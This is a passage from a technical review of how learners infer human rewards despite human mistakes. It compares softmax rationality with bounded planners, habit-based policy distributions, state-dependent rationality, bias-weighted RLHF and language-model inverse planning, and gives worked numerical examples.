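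The argument is weaker if the learner can see more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand whose opponent, Bob, has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and call because his confidence suggests he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning.

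### Choosing a family of biases in advance

A learner can avoid the absurd pairs of planner and reward by considering only a few kinds of planner. Evans and colleagues allow for softmax noise, hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. From a person's choices among restaurants, their learner infers how much each restaurant is worth to the person, which ones the person thinks are open, how they discount future rewards, and how noisy their choices are. It starts with a uniform prior over fixed ranges and applies Bayes' rule to every combination of values on a grid.

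The family includes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café without expecting to give in to the donuts. Beth is sophisticated, so she knows she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

Alice's walk says a lot about her preferences if we know how she discounts. Suppose the nearest donut store is three steps from her starting point and the café is six. After three steps towards the café, she is one step from a second donut store and three from the café. She divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and no noise, she sets off for the café only if

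café / 7 > donuts / 4

and turns off at the second store only if

café / 4 < donuts / 2

The café must therefore be worth between 1.75 and 2 times as much to her as the donuts. If k is 2, the range is 1.86 to 2.33, so a single walk can't determine both k and her preferences exactly.

Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker preferred the café. They then gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation on Alice's route and avoided it on Beth's.

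In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They suggested temptation less often than a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer donut store was open, or a simple preference for the second store. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, which can explain the route only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

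The last experiment showed three walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once by Beth's route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 27 of 50 participants also thought the person preferred it. We would expect far fewer to think so if people assumed that others like best whatever they choose most often.

These experiments show that onlookers reason about temptation and false beliefs. They can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because they compare them with other people's guesses. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior assigns less probability to very noisy behaviour.

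### Learning the planner with a neural network

A person's bias may not belong to any family researchers have thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They represented it with a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs a policy. The learner can fit the network to behaviour when it knows the rewards, or fit the rewards when it knows the planner.

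Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, to exclude absurd pairs. They then tested two versions of their learner, each with a further source of information. They gave the first version the true rewards in 7,000 gridworlds, trained the network on them, and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They gave the second version no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. For this version, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 gridworlds.

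They tested both versions on twelve simulated people: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a copy of each with added softmax noise. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. In the last column, an exact planner that assumes nearly optimal choice replaces the network.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choice | Network assumes softmax | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from an optimal start | Exact planner |
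|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Softmax noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter with softmax noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming a fixed one, but the version without known rewards needed the optimal start. When Shah and colleagues left it out, that version earned an average of only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet it correctly predicted the optimal person's moves in rearranged gridworlds 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% with the optimal start. The numbers it had learned helped its own network predict moves, but were of almost no use to a planner that treated them as rewards.

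Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. They judged that the benefit of learning a bias was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network, and recommended a middle ground between learning biases flexibly and assuming known human ones.

On average, the learned planners compare better with the exact planner than that verdict suggests, because the exact planner did very badly with some of the noisy people. But an exact planner with a suitable softmax might have done much better with them, and the table doesn't include one. The score is also lenient because, as the paper notes, a learner can often do well just by finding the best square, even if it misjudges all the others.

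Nobody is likely to have 7,000 tasks in which a real person's reward is known. A planner learned from such tasks would also share the weakness of a β calibrated on known rewards, because people may make different mistakes when the task changes. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of a constant planner very strong.

### How economists separate wants from beliefs

Economists study similar questions in dynamic discrete choice, which models people's decisions over time. They want the reward itself so they can predict the effects of changes that have never happened. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data are of little use for predicting the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and others (2022) estimated what car owners want and then simulated other tax rates, according to Rawat and Rust.

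A person's choices alone aren't enough to separate their discount factor, their rewards and their beliefs about what each action leads to. With ten states and three actions, the policy provides only 20 independent numbers, but there are 301 unknowns: one discount factor, 30 rewards and 270 independent transition probabilities.

Suppose a person waits for a bus 88% of the time and walks the rest of the time. Walking is worth 0 to them, and so is waiting for a bus that never comes. At β = 1, waiting must have an expected value of 2. If the person thinks the bus comes half the time, catching it is worth 4 to them. If they think it comes 80% of the time, catching it is worth 2.5.

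Economists usually make estimation possible by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. If records show that the bus comes half the time, the economist assumes the person expects this and infers that catching the bus has a value of 4. But if the person is an optimist who expects the bus 80% of the time, the economist mistakes optimism for a stronger wish to catch the bus.

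Economists also often treat the discount factor as known and use an outside option to fix one reward in each state. Rawat and Rust stress that if the chosen value is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly while mispredicting what people will do in new circumstances. But some predictions don't depend on that value, so an economist may be able to answer a particular question without knowing the whole reward.

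When the rewards are known, an observer can also infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win, so Anderson and others (2025) assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances. In the bus example, an observer who knows that catching the bus is worth 4 can infer that the person expects to catch it half the time.

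### Keeping every reward that is still possible

Another option is to assume a limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without describing the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a bound ε, the most reward that person could be losing compared with perfect behaviour. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

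Suppose Ann always goes to the café and Ben always goes to the shop, though both could also go to a bakery. The rewards of the three places sum to 1, and each person's choice is worth at most 0.1 less than the best option. The rewards of the café and the shop can then differ by at most 0.1, and the bakery's can't exceed either by more than 0.1. But a reward of one third for each place also satisfies these limits, and a machine using it would have no reason to prefer any of the three.

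Kim and colleagues choose from the set the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. If the bad policy is to always go to the bakery, the bakery gets 0 and the café gets between 0.45 and 0.55. The learner then relies on a second judgement that doesn't come from the data, about which behaviour is bad.

The method can provably recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' limitations complement one another in the right way. In a 20-by-20 gridworld with 20 portals, each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, this shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

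In a test with a small language model, five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

These tests suit the method because each demonstrator lacked different knowledge. Temptations that everyone shares would be harder to handle. If eating donuts lowers everyone's true reward by 0.3 and the bound is set at 0.1, the learner discards the true reward function, and more demonstrators can't restore it. A looser bound keeps the true function but lets in many false ones. The bound is also measured in true reward, which is unknown when the bound is set. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

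### What extra information is enough?

The most direct way to learn how people err is to watch them act when we know their rewards. If we pay Alice to reach a door, and she follows the payment when we move it from door to door, we can rule out that she ignores rewards or seeks the worst outcome. To use this result to infer what she wants for dinner, we still have to assume that she plans that choice in the same way.

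Varied situations help if the planner stays the same across them. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and trade off two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor treats patients who have a 25% chance of being ill but not those with a 15% chance. If she chooses well, she must think a missed illness is roughly three to six times as bad as a needless treatment. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously healthy, we could learn nothing about this trade-off from her decisions. The paper finds that uncertain cases can reveal a person's exact preferences even if their decisions are not optimal, but only in this restricted setting.

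Observing people in different situations does less to separate their errors from their preferences when the reward can take any form. Suppose Alice chooses the café 88% of the time when the donut store is out of the way, but only 12% of the time when she has to pass it. Hyperbolic discounting explains both figures, but so does a reward that makes donuts more valuable when she can smell them. We can't tell from her choices whether the smell changes what she wants or tempts her away from it.

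We could ask her whether she regrets the donuts. If she says she does, that is evidence for temptation, just as a smoker's wish to quit is. But the learner has to assume that her answer reflects what she wants rather than, say, what she thinks she ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change the values people report.

That leaves assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is acting against their own wishes. But in a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

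Evans and colleagues make such an assumption when they treat the preference Alice has when she sets out as her real one. Under that assumption, an observer can infer from her walks how strongly she discounts the future. Someone who thinks her real preference is the one she has at the door of the donut store could watch the same walks and conclude that her mistake was setting off for the café.

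## Which models of human error do better than a single softmax?

Several models do better than a single softmax on particular tasks, mainly because they model patterns in people's mistakes. They are more flexible than a single noise parameter but less flexible than a planner learned from scratch. Some allow for people who plan only a few steps ahead or temporarily pursue the wrong goal, and others for people who repeat the same mistake. But most tests measure how well a model matches onlookers' judgements or predicts the next action, and very few check whether it recovers the right reward.

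### Planning a few steps at a time

Suppose a person in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. They use their only key on the first door without fetching a second key, which they can no longer reach, so they will never get the red gem. A yellow gem lies in the open.

A softmax learner draws the wrong conclusion when someone who wants the red gem opens the door. Suppose opening it loses 10 units of reward for someone who wants the red gem, but only 2 for someone who wants the yellow one, because for them it is just a detour. With two options and β = 1, the softmax model predicts that the first person would open the door about once in 22,000 times and the second 12% of the time. Seeing the door opened therefore favours the yellow gem by 2,600 to 1. The error comes from the model's assumption of perfect foresight, under which someone who wants the red gem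 would almost never walk into the trap.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, treat such a mistake as the result of planning that stopped too soon. Their actor searches for a plan, follows it as far as it goes, and then searches again. A random budget limits how many positions the actor examines in each search. With the paper's main settings, the average is about 40. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that adds the cost of reaching a position to a rough estimate of the cost still to come:

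P(examine position s next) ∝ exp(−estimated total cost through s / γ)

Here γ is the noise in the search, not the discount factor. The model still uses a softmax, but it governs what the actor thinks about rather than what the actor does. Once a plan exists, the actor follows it exactly.

Only 12% of people who want the yellow gem would open the door. If 30% of people who want the red gem would overlook the second key and open the door, then seeing someone open it favours the red gem by 2.5 to 1.

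An exact calculation would have to sum over every plan the actor might have made, so Sequential Inverse Plan Search keeps a limited set of guesses, called particles, each of which combines a goal with a plan.

1. Start with several particles for each goal.
2. After each observed step, extend a particle's plan only if it has run out or does not cover the current position.
3. Give more weight to particles that predicted the observation well. The method allows for noisy observations, so a near miss lowers a particle's weight without eliminating it.
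4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones. The method can also propose new goals near the actor's position, or replan from the point where a particle's prediction went wrong.

This saves a lot of computation, because a softmax learner has to calculate the value of every action under every goal before it starts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tasks: a taxi task, the maze with keys and gems, spelling words with blocks, and a simulated attack on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step. The last column shows results for a softmax learner that received the whole path in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the states that mattered.

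| Task | Bounded planner | Softmax | Softmax given the path in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.16 s) | 86% (0.12 s) |
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block words, 5 goals | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Server attack, 20 goals | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The ordinary softmax learner was at chance in two of the larger tasks because its value calculations had not converged after 250,000 updates. This is strong evidence that the learner is slow, but it is little evidence about how people err. The softmax learner with advance knowledge was behind the bounded planner in three of the four tasks after the first quarter of the path, but later led in all four.

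The softmax learner was also underconfident. In the maze, it ranked the right gem first 80% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 0.42. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the bounded planner was more confident because it places the randomness in planning, so a few steps can reveal a whole plan. But the softmax learner may have been underconfident simply because its β, which they set to 1 by default, was too low. The comparison also favoured the bounded planner because that model had generated all the non-optimal test paths, with the same parameter settings.

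The bounded planner ranked the true goal first on 79% of maze trials and 73% of block trials using paths from five real people, but no other model was measured on that test. In a pilot study, eight people judged the goal on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The bounded planner's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their judgements, compared with 0.51 for the softmax learner with advance knowledge. On one path where the figure turned back for a key, the softmax learner kept giving the wrong gem a higher probability, because its noise level made undoing an earlier step quite likely.

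### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

People can also plan well for the wrong goal, or plan well and then take an action they didn't intend. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the bounded planner with both kinds of error. At each step, the actor may temporarily replace their goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". They may also, with a small fixed probability, take a random action. Unlike a softmax slip, this kind of slip is no less likely when its consequences are worse.

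Two experiments tested whether onlookers allow for these mistakes. The analysis covered 18 people who watched 16 animations of the maze with keys and gems, and 27 people who each watched 10 of the 16 animations of the block task. The animations paused at intervals, and participants picked the goal or goals they thought most likely. They earned money for giving the true goal a high probability.

The full model's correlation with the average judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, the highest overall in both. Alanqary and colleagues then removed one kind of mistake at a time.

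| Model | Maze | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Without mistaken goals | Not tested, as the goals were too simple to confuse | Poor on misspelled words |
| Without mistaken plans | Poor on short-sighted plans, slightly better than the full model on slips | Worse overall than the full model |
| Without mistaken actions | Poor on slips | Worst overall |
| Softmax | Poor on short-sighted plans, slightly better than the full model on slips | Poor on misspelled words, good on short-sighted plans |

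In an animation similar to the two-door example, participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the figure opened the first door. At that moment, the softmax model lowered the red gem's probability and raised the yellow gem's. When a figure spelled "paer", participants concluded that the intended word was "pear", while the softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

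The softmax did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, which surprised the researchers. They attributed this to the mistakes taking only one or two moves to undo, which made them look like slips. A single softmax therefore describes an actor fairly well if the actor's mistakes are brief, whatever caused them.

In the maze, the softmax model fitted best at β = 0.125, the lowest value tested. At that setting, it predicts that someone choosing between two steps that differ in value by 2 will take the worse one 44% of the time. The model could fit failed plans only with a β so low that it described the figure as barely purposeful, much as a low β made up for the lack of goal changes in a model tested by Baker and colleagues.

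The full model had more freedom to fit the judgements than the softmax did. In the block task it had five parameters and 48 combinations of settings, while the softmax had six values of β. Alanqary and colleagues checked that the full model's advantage held across most of those settings, which makes a lucky fit less likely, but they did not test the fitted models on new judgements. In a workshop version of the study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for every animation. This extra freedom improved the fit little, with reported correlations of 0.88 and 0.89.

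Participants did not need to identify the type of mistake to infer the intended goal. They noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the faulty maze animations and 70% of the faulty block animations, but correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

Observers can also depart from full inverse planning when they infer someone's goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 people a figure collecting parts for one of several products. People seemed to favour a product that the figure could easily finish from its current position, even if the figure had already passed up a shorter way to make that product. A model with this bias correlated at 0.92 with their ratings, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. The researchers chose nine tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the gap would probably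 be smaller on other tasks.

### Errors that repeat

Alice eats donuts evening after evening. If an observer knows that she values the café 1 unit more than donuts, a softmax with β = 1 gives a 27% chance that she eats donuts tomorrow, however often she has eaten them before.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the softmax to whole policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

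A person draws a policy once from a distribution and then keeps to it. The observer uses this distribution as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

Suppose Alice has one of two habits, going to the café 90% of the time or going for donuts 90% of the time. Counting one evening's reward, the café habit has an expected reward 0.8 higher, so at β = 1 the donut habit has a prior probability of 0.31. After four donut dinners, the odds that she has the donut habit are about 2,900 to 1, and the model predicts a 90% chance of donuts on the fifth evening.

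Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy. Training pushes the network to produce policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. A further setting favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. A second network, trained on 50,000 simulated runs, predicts a real person's next action from everything the person has done so far.

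They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The plain softmax predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people, though its only human data came from the roughly three-minute game it was predicting.

Those figures need correcting because most of the recorded actions were standing still. A version with no information about the reward scored almost as well as the full method, largely because it kept predicting that people would not move. When those actions were left out, the plain softmax improved and the version without a reward did badly. The policy distribution still beat the softmax, but by less than the original figures suggest. Both methods used β = 10, which the researchers chose so that simulated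 players would earn a reasonable score, rather than fitting it to people's behaviour.

A partner trained to play alongside the policy distribution also scored higher than one trained on the plain softmax in a test with a simulated teammate built from human recordings. Giving the partner a memory of its teammate's earlier actions made little difference, even though the method is meant to learn a person's habits.

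Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in all of these tests and left reward learning to future work. They argue that if the softmax cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot lead to the correct reward when the reward is unknown. This claim is too strong, because Skalse and Abate showed that a softmax learner can get the optimal policy right even when its choice probabilities are quite inaccurate. Still, a learner that treated errors as consistent would draw different conclusions from Alice's dinners.

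Now suppose the observer knows that Alice values one of the café and the donuts more by 1, but not which. Under the plain softmax, seven donut dinners gave odds of 1,100 to 1 for donuts. With the two habits, the odds level off at 2.2 to 1, because after the first few dinners the observer is sure of the habit and learns nothing more from seeing it again. The lower odds are much better if temptation explains the habit, but they leave the observer just as unsure about someone who really does prefer donuts. The limit also depends on how much reward the habit affects. If we count ten evenings' reward instead of one, it rises to about 3,000 to 1.

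### A separate β for each situation

People make more mistakes in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function of the state:

P(path) ∝ exp(−sum of β(s) × cost(s) over the states on the path)

If β varies by state, mistakes are still random, but they are more common where β(s) is low. This variation matters for reward learning because a wrong β is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if the true β is constant throughout the task.

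As with a single β, only the product of β(s) and cost(s) can be inferred from behaviour. Lerner describes both β and the cost as weighted sums of the state's features, and the two sets of weights can't be told apart using one person's data. The proposed remedy, as in IRLEED, is to watch several people who share a reward. This isn't enough if every state has its own free cost, because doubling one state's cost and halving everyone's β there leaves the products unchanged.

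The evidence is slight. Lerner recovered the weights of simulated people in one small gridworld, but did not run the planned comparisons with the plain softmax and the policy distribution.

### Comparisons that a bias may have distorted

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices through a softmax, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The May 2026 paper *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own β. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

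β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. The researchers tune both on validation data.

The judge assigns β based on both the question and the person's answer. In a famous puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge assigns a low β to someone who makes this error and a high β to someone who avoids it.

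Letting β vary between choices works like a weighted vote. Suppose three people give the biased answer and one gives the correct one. With any fixed β, the reward model scores the biased answer higher. If the biased choices each get a β of 0.2 and the correct one gets 0.9, the totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so the correct answer wins. If the biased choices each got 0.4, their total would be 1.2 and the correct answer would lose.

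The main experiment used about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. The human choices were simulated, with the biased answer preferred three times out of four. The language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before this training. After it, the model scored 67.6% with the varying β but less than 2% with every fixed β. When five out of six choices were biased, the varying β still reached 53.5%. A smaller set of 205 questions showed the same pattern, with 49.2% for the varying β and 9 to 10% for the fixed ones, but only 21 of those questions were in the test.

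The gains came from the judge. On the 21 biases where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. On the four where its accuracy was close to chance, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently backwards. The main comparisons were with fixed and random values of β, so they do not show how much the human choices added to the judge's output.

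β no longer measures a person's noise here, because it depends on what they chose. If the correct answer is worth 1 more, a β of 0.9 gives it a probability of 0.71, and a β of 0.2 gives the biased answer 0.45. These add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as a rule for discounting suspicious evidence than as a model of how people err.

### Inverse planning with language models

The bounded planner and its extensions need a researcher to write down the rules of each task. Two systems from 2025 use language models for much of that work and differ in how they handle noise.

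*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a scene description into a formal model of the world and the actor. The language model also converts the images into positions and actions, and a Bayesian program then infers goals, beliefs, rewards or costs. The actor still chooses by softmax over action values. The formula has no separate β, which in effect fixes β at 1, so the range of rewards and costs the language model writes also affects how noisy the actor is.

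On the food-truck stories, the system's judgements correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. When the language model answered directly from its own formal description, without the Bayesian program, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.19. OpenAI's o3, a larger reasoning model, reached 0.52 and 0.45. It came closer to the full system in the maze with keys and gems, and did slightly better on one version where keys opened doors of a different colour. The language models in these tests are now old, so the results are better evidence for combining a language model with a Bayesian program than for what a current model could do alone.

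*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the language model estimate the probabilities too. The model proposes a few possible goals and beliefs, then estimates how likely each action would be under each of them. There is no β to set or calibrate, because the assumption about human error is implicit in these estimates. This is a weakness if language models overestimate how rational people are, as Liu, Geng and colleagues found.

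The system also chooses which mental states to include. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. A model that leaves out her actions gives a 0.50 probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. The system then adds her action and her goal, since someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged flowers.

Across five sets of questions about mental states, the system answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. Models specified by hand for each set reached 82.7%. The system keeps adding detail to its model, with a small penalty for each addition, until its confidence in an answer is high enough. But a badly wrong model can also produce a confident answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes misses a relevant mental state, and that its probabilities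 can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

### What the extra detail costs

More computation is the easiest drawback to accept. The bounded planner often needs less computation than a softmax in large tasks, since one version of the block task has 400,000 possible arrangements of eight blocks. The policy distribution needs more, because it has to train on a population of policies, and AutoToM needs many calls to a language model for each question.

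Extra parameters are a bigger concern when the reward is unknown, because each one adds another way to explain the same behaviour. Some improvements, such as the correction for near-identical paths in *LESS is More*, avoid this problem by adding no new theory of error. The corrected model predicted how often people chose each option more accurately than the softmax did.

A model with many kinds of error can also lead an assistant to dismiss behaviour as a mistake when it should revise its estimate of what the person wants. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 20 to 1 that Ben wants salad for lunch rather than a burger. If he wanted a burger, he would buy one 90% of the time. If he wanted salad and made only rare slips, he would buy a burger 2% of the time, so the assistant would need to see him buy only one burger to conclude that he probably wants burgers. If the model instead assumes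 that temptation would lead him to buy a burger 40% of the time when he wanted salad, the assistant would need to see him buy four in a row to reach the same conclusion.

If the assistant instead assigns a 40% chance to Ben being a salad lover who gives in to temptation almost every day, no number of burgers will convince it that he prefers burgers. The odds settle at 8 to 1 that he prefers salad, and the assistant treats every later burger as another lapse. This assistant avoids the softmax learner's overconfidence about Alice, but its first guess about Ben is nearly impossible to correct from his behaviour alone.

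*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* acknowledges that overriding what people choose risks paternalism, but says it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is reasonable for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer whatever anyone wants. But the right lunch for Ben depends on what he wants, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as what he says when asked, before treating his burgers as errors.
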